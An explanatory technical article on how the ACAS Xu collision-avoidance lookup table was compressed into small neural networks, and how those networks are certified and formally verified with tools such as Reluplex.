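# Verifying the neural networks that replaced the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance table

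## What is ACAS Xu, and what does it mean to verify software against requirements?

ACAS Xu (Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu) is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks nearby traffic and issues an instruction to turn, climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed to succeed TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System that airliners carry today. Both TCAS and ACAS X are now international standards (Katz, 2025). TCAS follows a large collection of rules, while ACAS X looks up its decisions in a table that a computer optimised beforehand (Holland, 2013).

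The table for unmanned aircraft was very large, so to fit it into ordinary avionics, researchers compressed an early version of it into small neural networks. Those networks became the most used test case for proving mathematical statements about neural networks. Unlike most trained networks, they can be checked against a complete reference, because the table contains an answer for every state on its grid.

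### From an encounter to an advisory

The model behind the table is a Markov decision process, a standard way of describing choices whose results are partly a matter of chance. Kochenderfer (2011) set collision avoidance up in this form in a report for MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The designer lists the states an encounter can be in and the actions available in each, estimates how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and attaches rewards or penalties to what happens on the way. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) carries a heavy penalty. An alert carries a light one, because needless alerts disrupt traffic. The score Q of taking action a in state s is then the immediate reward plus the expected score of the best choice one step later:

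Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here R is the immediate reward, P is the probability of reaching each possible next state s′, the sum is over those states, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Dynamic programming solves this equation by starting at the end of the encounter, where the outcome is known, and working backwards.

Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose the score drops by 1,000 points for a near mid-air collision (NMAC) and by 5 for a turn. If flying on leads to an NMAC with a probability of 2%, and turning reduces that to 0.1%, then flying on scores −20 and turning scores −6, so the system advises a turn. If the intruder is further away and the risk from flying on is only 0.3%, flying on scores −3 and a turn scores −5 at best, so the system gives no alert. The real penalties are more detailed. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft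 Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes one that lowers the score for ending an alert while the two aircraft would still pass within 4,000 ft of each other if both flew straight on.

Most of the neural-network work concerns the horizontal half of ACAS Xu, which chooses among five advisories. Clear of conflict (COC) means that no avoidance turn is necessary. Weak left and weak right are turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right are turns at 3 degrees per second. Seven variables describe the encounter between the aircraft that carries the system (the ownship) and the aircraft it must avoid (the intruder). The right-hand column below gives their values for one encounter in which a slower aircraft follows the ownship at the same height.

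| Variable | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | 20,000 ft |
| θ | angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π (directly behind) |
| ψ | intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's heading | 0 (same direction) |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | 600 ft/s |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 400 ft/s |
| τ | time until loss of vertical separation | 0 s |
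| a_prev | previous advisory | COC |

To look this encounter up, the system uses the previous advisory to select a table, then rounds each of the other six values to the nearest value on the grid. This leads to a single entry with five numbers, one per advisory. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) studies tables in which these numbers are expected costs and the system picks the advisory with the lowest, whereas the table that Julian and colleagues describe contains scores and the system picks the highest. For this encounter, the system picks COC. Boniol and colleagues checked every grid state in which an intruder follows almost directly behind the ownship, on nearly the same heading, no faster than the ownship and between 8,500 and 62,000 ft away, and found COC in all five tables.

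This is consistent with the geometry, since the gap grows by 200 ft every second and the straight paths, projected backwards, were closest 100 seconds ago. If the same intruder were instead 20,000 ft straight ahead and flying towards the ownship (θ = 0, ψ = π), the distance, speeds and τ would be unchanged, but the aircraft would close at 1,000 ft/s and meet in 20 seconds. The table's output also depends on the previous advisory. Julian and colleagues show that after a weak right the table is biased towards further right turns, which reduces reversals during an encounter. A larger τ shrinks the region of strong turns, because the aircraft then have more vertical separation.

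Sensors never give the exact state in flight, so ACAS Xu works with a set of possible states, each with a weight, and issues the advisory with the best weighted score over the whole set. When there are several intruders, it can add up the scores for each of them or use only the worst case. Both steps need the scores, so a list of the best advisories would not be enough. The system also adjusts the stored scores with what Julian and colleagues call online costs, which let designers tune its behaviour, for example to stop strong alerts from ending too early. It must do all this within a second, because a new advisory is due every second, and there may be up to 30 intruders.

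### Why the size of the table was a problem

The optimisation produced hundreds of gigabytes of numbers. Engineers then cut the table by a factor of 180 by removing grid states in areas where neighbouring values changed smoothly. This left about 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which take up 2.4 GB at four bytes per number. Julian and colleagues call this reduced version the original table, and they measure their networks against it rather than against the optimiser's full output.

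A modern computer can easily hold 2 GB, but certifying new computer hardware for an aircraft is slow and expensive, so a solution that runs on legacy equipment is valuable. There is no formal storage limit for such equipment, but Julian and colleagues judged that anything under 120 MB, a twentieth of the size of the thinned table, would be small enough. Earlier work on the airliner version had found it harmless to store each number in two bytes instead of four, but doing so still leaves a table of about 1.2 GB.

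Newer avionics still have too little memory for the table-based system. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest variants of GE Aerospace's flight management computer have 512 MB of memory, while embedding the system requires at least 4 GiB.

### Which table?

In the research literature, "ACAS Xu" refers to several different tables, and a result for one does not necessarily hold for another. The table of 120 million states is a prototype, and the 45 public networks that most verification papers analyse also come from an early prototype table.

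Boniol and colleagues describe five tables in the published standard, one for each previous advisory. Each table has 10 values of τ, 41 of ρ, 39 of θ, 39 of ψ and 12 for each of the two speeds. That makes 89.8 million states per table and about 449 million in total. The prototype's figure of 120 million already includes all five previous advisories, so the comparable figure for the standard is 449 million, not 90 million.

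HCAS (horizontal) and VCAS (vertical) are simplified open-source systems modelled on early ACAS X prototypes. HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 ft/s, which removes two variables. VCAS replaces the turn advisories with nine advisories about climbing and descending, and describes the encounter by relative altitude and vertical speeds.

| | Prototype table | Standard tables | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
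| Structure | one grid over seven variables | 5 tables of 10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 | 40 grids of 32 × 41 × 41 | 9 grids of 65 × 39 × 39 × 41 |
| States in total | about 120 million | about 449 million | about 2.2 million | about 36 million |
| Storage | over 2 GB | 944 MB per table | small | moderate |
| Best advisory | highest score | lowest cost | highest score | highest score |

Christensen and colleagues compress both HCAS and VCAS, but call them proofs of concept and warn against treating the resulting sizes as estimates for a production system. They also estimate that each part of a full ACAS Xu would have roughly 1.2 billion states. They get this number by applying a grid like that of HCAS to the whole range of speeds and distances in the standard, not by counting entries in the published tables.

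Papers also use different conventions. If a table lists costs, choosing the advisory with the highest value gives the worst advisory in every state. Christensen and colleagues describe τ as the time to closest approach, whereas Julian and colleagues and Boniol and colleagues define it as the time until vertical separation is lost. These quantities differ whenever the aircraft start at different heights.

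The differences between the prototype and the standard make some evidence about the networks harder to interpret. For example, Boniol and colleagues compared five of the public networks with the standard tables. Where a network and the tables disagree, the network may be wrong, or the prototype may differ from the standard, and the comparison alone is not enough to tell which.

### The standard and its status

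EUROCAE in Europe and RTCA in the United States, two bodies that write avionics standards, published *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* in December 2020 as ED-275 and DO-386, respectively. The RTCA edition has 1,935 pages in two volumes. Volume I sets performance standards for the equipment, and Volume II describes the algorithms. In the EUROCAE edition, the algorithm volume has 764 pages and divides the system into a module that detects and tracks aircraft and a module that resolves threats. The threat-resolution module has a vertical part for climbs and descents and a horizontal part for turns.

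The algorithm volume does not cover how the designers optimised the lookup tables. It does specify that the working algorithm counts as correct where it conflicts with the written description. This matters for verification because ACAS Xu's executable logic already takes precedence over the prose, even before anyone proposes to treat a table as a specification. EUROCAE has since listed a revision, ED-275A, as a draft with a target publication date of 30 June 2026.

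Ikhana, an unmanned NASA aircraft, carried ACAS Xu in successful flight tests in 2014. In 2023 the FAA still considered ACAS Xu to be under development, according to Maggard (2023) in *Collision Avoidance Systems*. Even for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, no manufacturer had yet applied for certification under the current US order. In April 2026, Sampson (2026) reported in *Reliable Robotics flight tests validate detect and avoid capability for uncrewed aircraft* that the company had completed flight tests of a system based on ACAS X under an FAA contract.

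No neural version of ACAS Xu appears to have entered service, and the public networks remain research objects. Other implementations may be possible, since RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X)*, the sister standard for airliners, allows them if the applicant shows equivalent performance and the result still works with other aircraft's equipment. A neural network would still have to pass the ordinary approval process for airborne software.

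### Verification against requirements

For civil aircraft that process usually follows DO-178C, a software standard that EUROCAE issues in Europe as ED-12C. It grades software by the harm a failure could do, from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it would not affect safety. Higher levels need more evidence. According to Maggard, the FAA requires Level B for TCAS II and ACAS Xa wherever a failure could, without warning, lead to a missing or incorrect advisory. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first accept learned components only below the two highest levels. If ACAS Xu were also held to Level B, that limit would rule out a neural version at first.

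The core of the process is requirements-based verification, in which developers write down what the software must do and then show that it does each of those things and nothing else. They start with requirements for the whole system and break them down into requirements for its parts. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, gives the example of a hypothetical camera system that reads signs beside airport runways. The system must recognise a sign less than 75 m away, which becomes a requirement for the image-processing component to recognise signs between 10 and 30 pixels high. A separate limit of 500 milliseconds for the system becomes 100 milliseconds for the component. Engineers can check whether each lower requirement follows from the one above it, then test whether the component meets it.

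Traceability links the requirements to the code. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) stress in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* that the link must run in both directions. Tracing each requirement to the code that implements it exposes anything the programmers forgot, and tracing each line of code back to a requirement that justifies it exposes anything they added without being asked.

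Testers then derive their tests from the requirements. They choose inputs and work out the expected results from what the software is supposed to do, not from the code. While the tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they exercise, a measure called structural coverage. At Level C the tests must reach every statement, at Level B they must also take every decision both ways, and at Level A they must show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome on its own. If no test reaches some piece of code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

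A lookup-table version of ACAS Xu fits this scheme fairly well. The program that reads the table is short, and one requirement might be that it returns the advisory with the lowest cost at the grid point nearest a given state. A tester can run the program on the case of the slow aircraft behind the ownship and check that it returns COC. Other tests would cover states halfway between two grid values, distances beyond the end of the grid, and ties between advisories. The table itself is data, so an inspector can compare the copy on board with the published one number by number. The designers have to determine separately, with simulations and flight tests, whether the table contains good decisions.

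A neural network replaces the stored numbers with a formula. The ACAS Xu networks are ReLU ("rectified linear unit") networks, which consist of a chain of layers. Each unit in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and adds a constant. If the result x is positive, the unit outputs x, and otherwise it outputs zero, which is written max(0, x). Training adjusts the weights and constants until the network's outputs come close to the scores in the table. Two units can produce a tent-shaped graph. For example, max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) is zero for negative x, rises with slope 1 until x = 1, and then falls with slope −1. As long as the same units stay positive and the others stay at zero, the whole network is a linear formula, so its graph consists of flat pieces that join without jumps. Such a function is called piecewise linear. Julian and colleagues point out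 that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers. This growth lets a small network imitate a large table, but it also means that nobody can simply inspect the pieces one by one.

Neural networks fit DO-178C badly. Their behaviour comes from training data, so there may be no written requirement that fixes the correct output for a given input. In the runway-sign example, the accuracy requirement is an average precision above 95%, which does not specify which signs the network may miss. Traceability also fails because no individual weight implements any particular requirement, and Vidot and colleagues conclude that tracing can then no longer show that the implementation is complete. Structural coverage loses its meaning too, because every input passes through the same multiplications and additions. Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that a single test case can achieve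 100% coverage, so full coverage does not rule out unintended behaviour between the tested inputs. For ACAS Xu, the table can supply the missing requirements, since it fixes an advisory for every state on the grid, but it does not make the weights traceable.

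## How was the table turned into neural networks?

Julian and colleagues treated the prototype table as 120 million worked examples. Each grid state is an input, the five scores stored for it are the correct outputs, and training searches for a formula that reproduces those scores using far fewer than 600 million numbers. Developers usually hold back part of their data to test a model on unfamiliar inputs. Because the table covers the whole grid, Julian and colleagues could train on every grid state and then measure the error at each one, although this doesn't measure the error between grid states. Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, even encouraged overfitting, the close memorising of training data that developers normally try to prevent.

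Simpler methods did not work well enough. A linear formula had a root mean square error of 17.9 points, hardly better than giving every state the same average score. Ordinary file compression would shrink the table on disk, but the system would have to unpack it into memory before use. In an earlier paper, *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues exploited repetition within the table, such as the mirror symmetry between left and right turns. Their most faithful version changed the best advisory in only 0.34% of states but took up 813 MB. The smallest was 173 MB, still above the 120 MB target, and changed the best advisory in 11.61% of states.

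Decision trees were the best alternative to a neural network. A tree applies a chain of tests such as "is the distance below 8,000 ft?", and each chain ends in a stored set of average scores. Julian and colleagues judged the trees by their policy error, the share of grid states in which the compressed version's advisory differs from the table's. Trees of up to 100 MB had a policy error of over 6%.

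### Why squared error was not enough

The usual way to fit a formula to numbers is to minimise the mean squared error, which here is the squared difference between the network's score and the table's score, averaged over all the examples. This gave accurate scores but often the wrong advisory, because the two best scores are close together in many states and a small error in each can swap them. The network trained this way gave the same advisory as the table in only 72–74% of the states where the table advises a turn.

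Training a network only to name the best advisory would avoid the problem, but ACAS Xu also needs the scores. Julian and colleagues instead changed the loss, the quantity that training minimises. An error that raises the best advisory's score or lowers another's does not affect the choice of advisory, because it widens the gap between them. Errors in the opposite direction can change the choice, so the new loss penalises them more heavily. The extra penalty is four times as large for the best advisory as for the others, since each state has one best advisory and four others.

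Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, write out a later version of this loss, which they used for HCAS and VCAS. Let e be the network's score minus the table's score, N the number of advisories, and c a constant that they set to 40. With the highest score as the best, the loss for each advisory is:

- e² if the advisory is the best one and its score is too high, or if it is another advisory and its score is too low
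- c(e² + |e|) if it is another advisory and its score is too high
- c(N − 1)(e² + |e|) if it is the best one and its score is too low

The |e| term was not in the 2018 version. It keeps up the pressure to correct small errors, which almost vanish when squared.

In an invented example, the table scores a weak right at −5.0 and COC at −5.4 in one state, and two candidate networks reproduce the other three scores exactly.

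| | Table | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for weak right | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.7 |
| Score for COC | −5.4 | −5.1 | −5.7 |
| Advisory | weak right | COC | weak right |
| Sum of squared errors | | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Asymmetric loss | | 78 | 0.18 |

Both networks are off by 0.3 on two scores, so squared error gives each a loss of 0.18. Under the asymmetric loss, network A's loss is 40 × 4 × (0.09 + 0.3) = 62.4 for the weak right and 40 × (0.09 + 0.3) = 15.6 for COC, or 78 in total. Network B's loss is still 0.18, so training favors B over A.

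With the asymmetric loss, the network kept 90–94% of the turn advisories. It preserved the order of the remaining advisories much less well. In the 2016 version, Julian, Lopez and colleagues found that the best advisory changed in 2.07% of states, but the ordering of the best two changed in 23.83%. The ordering matters when a system adds up scores over several possible states or several intruders, because an advisory that is second best in each can have the best total score.

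### From one large network to 45 small ones

The first network took all seven variables as inputs and returned five scores. It had six hidden layers and about 600,000 parameters (weights and constants), which occupied 2.4 MB, a thousandth the size of the table. Training took four days on four graphics processors. Its policy error was 2.02%, and only the largest decision trees had a lower error.

This 2.02% is an average over a grid that consists mostly of easy states. If the network gets at least 6% of the turn advisories wrong but errs in only 2.02% of all states, turns can make up at most about a third of the table. The standard tables are similarly uneven. Damour and colleagues report that COC is the advisory in 95% of states beyond 10,000 ft, but in only 15% of states within 5,000 ft. Their networks became less accurate as the range shrank, so the error close to the intruder can be much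 higher than the average.

Julian and colleagues then ran the large network through 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise. The probability of an NMAC fell from 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ with the table to 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ with the network, and alerts and reversals (switches from a turn in one direction to a turn in the other) also became slightly rarer. The network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. One evaluation took 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer, but with many intruders the system may need hundreds of evaluations every second on much slower hardware.

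One way to speed up a network is to remove the connections with the smallest weights and retrain what remains. Researchers had removed 90% of the connections in image-recognition networks without harming them, but in the ACAS Xu network, both the score error and the policy error had doubled by the time 60% of the connections were gone. Even removing that many would not have made the network close to 50 times faster.

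Julian and colleagues got better results by dividing the table by previous advisory and τ, the time until loss of vertical separation, and training a separate small network on each part. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) lists the nine values of τ: 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. With five previous advisories, this makes 45 networks. Each network has five inputs (distance, two angles and two speeds), and the system evaluates only one network for any given state. The networks in the 2018 paper have six hidden layers of 45 units and about 11,000 parameters each. Together they need no more storage than the large network, and they take 3% less time than the table.

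The 45 public networks are slightly different. According to Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, they have six hidden layers with 300 units in total, or 50 per layer, and the lowest score marks the best advisory. The layer sizes imply 13,305 parameters per network:

(5 × 50 + 50) + 5 × (50 × 50 + 50) + (50 × 5 + 5) = 300 + 12,750 + 255 = 13,305

*DeepSafe* (2017), a study of one of these networks, used 2,662,704 labelled inputs, about a forty-fifth of 120 million. Each input has five scores, so the network replaces about 13.3 million numbers with 13,305 parameters, again a reduction by a factor of about 1,000. The public networks have 50 units per layer rather than 45, so the simulation results in the 2018 paper may not apply to them exactly.

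Splitting on τ may not have been ideal. Boniol and colleagues later compressed the standard tables exactly, using binary decision diagrams, and found that τ influenced the advisory less than the other variables did.

### Two repairs

By this time Julian and colleagues had switched to an updated table because the earlier one produced too many split alerts, in which the system gives a turn, then COC, then another turn in the same encounter. They tested the small networks against the updated table in 10 million simulated encounters, so these results are not comparable with those for the large network.

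| | P(NMAC) | P(alert) | P(reversal) | P(split alert) | Relative runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6705 | 0.0270 | 0.0969 | 1 |
| First array of 45 networks | 1.846 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5668 | 0.0475 | 0.0701 | 0.97 |
| After removing the COC penalty from the training data | 1.564 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6098 | 0.0435 | 0.0754 | 0.97 |
| After also training with online costs | 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6513 | 0.0314 | 0.0801 | 0.97 |

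The first array was worse than the table. It alerted less often, had 25% more NMACs, and reversed its turns far more often. Julian and colleagues traced these problems to two features of the training data.

One was the penalty on COC for ending an alert while the two aircraft are still due to pass within 4,000 ft of each other. Most penalties in the table fade gradually into neighbouring states because dynamic programming passes them backwards through time. This penalty does not, because once the system issues COC, the previous advisory is COC and the penalty no longer applies at the next step. The score of COC therefore changes abruptly at the 4,000 ft boundary. For example, two distant intruders flying towards the ownship on parallel tracks, one offset by 3,900 ft and the other by 4,100 ft, are in almost the same state, but the score of COC is −15 or lower for the first and close to zero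 for the second.

A ReLU network is a continuous function, so it can only imitate a cliff with a very steep slope. This uses up units that the network needs elsewhere, and the fit suffers even in states far from the cliff. But the penalty follows from a short calculation. If dx and dy are the components of the intruder's velocity relative to the ownship, then

dx = v_int cos ψ − v_own, dy = v_int sin ψ

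t = −ρ(dx cos θ + dy sin θ) / (dx² + dy²)

where t is the time to closest approach. Moving the intruder along its relative path for t seconds gives the distance at that moment. For a head-on encounter at 20,000 ft with speeds of 600 and 400 ft/s, dx is −1,000 ft/s and dy is zero, so t is 20 seconds and the distance is zero. The penalty would then apply if the previous advisory had been a turn.

Julian and colleagues therefore removed the penalty from the training data and had ordinary code add it back to the network's output. The network then produced 6% more NMACs than the table, down from 25%. The network no longer determines the advisory by itself, so anyone checking the advisories that reach the aircraft has to include the added code.

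There were still too many reversals, this time because of the asymmetric loss. To keep a strong turn going, the online costs lower the scores of COC and the weak turns. But the asymmetric loss widens the gap between the best advisory and the rest, so the same adjustment often fails to change the network's choice.

In another invented example, the table scores a weak left at −5.0 and a strong left at −5.5, and the online cost takes 1 point off the weak left. The strong left now has the better table score, −5.5 to −6.0. A network that has learned −4.6 and −5.8 has made only lightly penalized errors, but after the same adjustment its scores are −5.6 and −5.8, so it still picks the weak left.

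The remedy was to apply the online costs to the table first, then use the resulting best advisory as the "best" one in the loss. The target scores stayed the same. In the example, training would now penalise too low a score for the strong left rather than for the weak left. Reversals fell from 4.75% in the first array to 3.14%, still above the table's 2.70%. The final networks had slightly fewer NMACs than the table, as well as fewer alerts and split alerts.

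If every encounter counted equally, the table would have had 1,472 NMACs in 10 million encounters and the final networks 1,451. This small difference suggests that the networks performed about as well as the table on these encounters, and is only weak evidence that they were safer.

### How can a copy do better than its original?

The table is itself an approximation, because the system rounds every encounter to the nearest grid state. A network can take the exact measurements as inputs and return scores that change smoothly between grid states.

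Suppose the grid has entries at 10,000 ft and 12,000 ft. A turn scores 6 points better than COC at 10,000 ft, and COC scores 2 points better than the turn at 12,000 ft. With nearest-neighbour lookup, an approaching aircraft triggers the turn at the midpoint, 11,000 ft. If the scores changed in a straight line between the two entries, the alert would come 500 ft earlier, at 11,500 ft. Elsewhere on the grid, smoothing could delay an alert instead.

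Julian and colleagues describe one simulated encounter in which the network alerted seven seconds before the table and avoided a near mid-air collision (NMAC), and another in which it avoided one by turning in the opposite direction to the table. In a similar case from Julian, Lopez and colleagues, the aircraft following the table turned left too late, tried to reverse and pass behind the intruder, and ended up in an NMAC. The aircraft following the network turned left earlier and passed safely in front.

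These examples show that smoothing can help, but not that it accounts for the whole improvement. According to the 2016 paper, earlier alerts also often mean more unnecessary ones, and its encounters concentrate on near misses. It was not yet known whether the reduction in alerts would hold in a broader sample of traffic.

A lower collision rate also doesn't show that a copy is faithful. One of the symmetry-based compressions in the 2016 paper changed the best advisory in 5.98% of states, yet it lowered the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) from 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.296 × 10⁻⁴ by alerting in 65% of encounters instead of 55%. If the table is the specification, every changed advisory is an error, including those that prevented a collision.

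### Agreement with the standard tables

In 2026 Boniol and colleagues compared five of the public networks, one for each previous advisory, with the tables in the published standard. They separated the states where the table's advisory is COC from those where it is a turn.

| Network | Agreement where the table gives COC | Agreement where the table gives a turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
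| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

Boniol and colleagues conclude that the networks are weakest where correct behaviour matters most. Turn regions are narrower and have more complicated boundaries than the large COC regions, so some difference is expected. But 57–70% is far below the 90–94% that Julian and colleagues measured, and approximation error is only one possible reason for the gap.

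The most important alternative explanation is the change of table, since even a perfect copy of the prototype would disagree with the standard wherever the two differ. The 90–94% figure is also for the large network, not the small ones. Each public network covers a single value of τ, while the standard tables have ten. Boniol and colleagues do not say whether they limited the test to the matching value, and if they included the others, some of the disagreement would come from using a network outside its range. The percentages also treat a weak left in place of a strong left the same as a COC in place of a strong left, although the second mistake is much more serious.

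The figures are good evidence that these five networks could not replace the standard tables, but they do not measure how well the compression method would work on those tables.

Outside researchers do not have the table used to train the public networks, so they cannot compare the two to determine how much of the gap is approximation error. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023), which modifies the networks to remove faults, used random inputs and the original network's scores in place of the unavailable training data. This method can measure how much a repair changes a network, but not how far the original network was from the table.

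HCAS and VCAS do not have this problem, because their code is open and anyone can regenerate the tables. Julian and Kochenderfer report that their networks give the correct advisory 97.9% of the time for HCAS and 94.9% for VCAS. Both figures are averages over all advisories, so here too the errors may be larger in the turn or climb regions.

At least one confirmed error in the public networks is unrelated to the change of table. While testing properties of the networks with their proof tool, Reluplex, Katz and colleagues found an input on which a network was inconsistent with the prototype table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to correct it by retraining.

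## How can a property of these networks be proved?

Katz and colleagues found that faulty input with a method that covers every input in a region at once, including those between grid states. A property consists of a region X of inputs and a condition Y on the outputs, and it holds if the output satisfies Y for every input in X. A verifier is a program that checks a property by searching for a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output violates Y. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network once. If the verifier shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property. Testing can refute a property but not prove it, because X contains too many inputs to try.

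Proving a property of a ReLU network is very hard in the worst case. *Reluplex* proves that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network could also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Each clause of the puzzle needs at least one of three values q₁, q₂ and q₃ to be 1 rather than 0, and a single ReLU unit can check this, because 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. Whether a proof for the ACAS Xu networks is fast therefore depends on the networks themselves as well as on the verifier.

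### A network small enough to check by hand

The tent-shaped function from the first section is a network with two ReLU units:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, x − 1), y = a − 2b

Take X to be all x from 0 to 2, and let the property be that y is at most 1.

The simplest method passes intervals through the network. If x is between 0 and 2, then a is between 0 and 2 and b is between 0 and 1. The largest y these intervals allow is 2 − 2·0 = 2, which is too loose a bound to prove the property. The bound is loose because the method ignores the connection between units that depend on the same input. It combines a = 2 with b = 0, but a reaches 2 only at x = 2, where b is 1.

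Splitting a unit into its two cases restores the connection:

- If b is inactive, x is at most 1 and b = 0. Then y = x, which is at most 1.
- If b is active, x is at least 1 and b = x − 1. Then y = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x, which is also at most 1.

The other unit needs no split, since x is never negative. The two cases cover all of X, so the property holds. If the property were instead that y is at most 0.9, the active case would produce a counterexample, such as x = 1.05, where y = 0.95.

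A verifier can also split the input range instead of the units. On the piece from 0 to 1, intervals give y ≤ 1. On the piece from 1 to 2 they give y ≤ 2, but halving that piece gives y ≤ 1.5 on the left and y ≤ 1 on the right. Three pieces therefore prove that y is at most 1.5. Further splits can bring the bound as close to 1 as desired, but never exactly to 1.

The third method, linear bound propagation, bounds each unit's output between straight lines rather than two numbers. Throughout X, b lies on or above the line 0.5(x − 1), so y ≤ x − 2 · 0.5(x − 1) = 1, which proves the property without any split. The result depends on the slope of the line. Lines with slopes of 0 and 1 also lie on or below b, but each gives only y ≤ 2.

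### Reluplex

Most of an ACAS Xu network is linear, and so are the limits on X. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, either finds values that satisfy all of them or shows there are none. It can't handle the max(0, x) in each unit. A verifier could split every unit into its two cases and run simplex on each combination, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

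Reluplex ("ReLU with simplex") avoids most of these splits. It treats each unit's input and output as separate variables, which may temporarily violate the ReLU relation. It starts with every variable at zero and repairs violated constraints one at a time, first the linear ones and then the ReLU pairs.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with one input, x, and two units. The first unit receives x, the second receives −x, and the network's output is the sum of the two units' outputs. They ask whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1.

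| Step | x | Unit 1 in | Unit 1 out | Unit 2 in | Unit 2 out | Output | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | output is below 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | output is not the sum of the units |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | unit 1 turns 0 into 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | unit 1 does not receive x |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | unit 2 does not receive −x |
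| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The search ends with x = 0.5 without splitting any units. On larger networks, some pairs break again after each repair. When Reluplex has repaired the same pair five times, it splits the pair's unit and checks the active and inactive cases separately.

Each split also tightens the bounds on other units. If a unit's input can then only be positive, or only negative, that unit becomes linear and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units made all the others linear. When a case ends in a contradiction, Reluplex identifies which split caused it. If the cause was the fifth of eight nested splits, it undoes the last three at once instead of trying their alternatives.

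General-purpose tools did much worse than Reluplex. Katz and colleagues gave each tool four hours for each of eight simple queries. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three and timed out whenever it had to split cases. Of four general logic solvers, two solved two queries each and the others solved none.

### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the 45 public networks, in which the advisory with the lowest score is best. The times below are totals over all the networks tested, and the count for property 2 excludes the nine networks whose previous advisory is clear of conflict (COC).

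| | Property in words | Networks | Result in 2017 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score of COC is at most 1,500 | all 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 h |
| 2 | In the same region, COC is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 h |
| 3 | If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is not COC | 42 | all proved | 7.8 h |
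| 4 | If the intruder is straight ahead and flying away more slowly than the ownship, the advisory is not COC | 42 | all proved | 3.5 h |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is strong right | COC, τ = 0 s | proved | 5.4 h |
| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the advisory is COC | COC, τ = 0 s | proved | 50 h |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | COC, τ = 100 s | timed out | |
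| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left, the advisory is weak left or COC | weak left, τ = 100 s | refuted | 11 h |
| 9 | If an intruder is near, the advisory is strong left even after a weak right | weak right, τ = 5 s | proved | 28 h |
| 10 | If the intruder is far away, the advisory is COC | strong left, τ = 20 s | proved | 5.5 h |

The wording is looser than the formal statements. Property 3, for example, covers only a small region:

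- Inputs: 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 ft, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 rad, ψ ≥ 3.10 rad, v_own ≥ 980 ft/s, v_int ≥ 960 ft/s
- Output: COC does not have the lowest score
- Networks: all except the three with COC as the previous advisory and τ = 60, 80 or 100 s

Property 8 covers a much larger region, in which the intruder is behind the ownship and to its right and flies in nearly the same direction:

- Inputs: 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760 ft, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1 rad, both speeds between 600 and 1,200 ft/s
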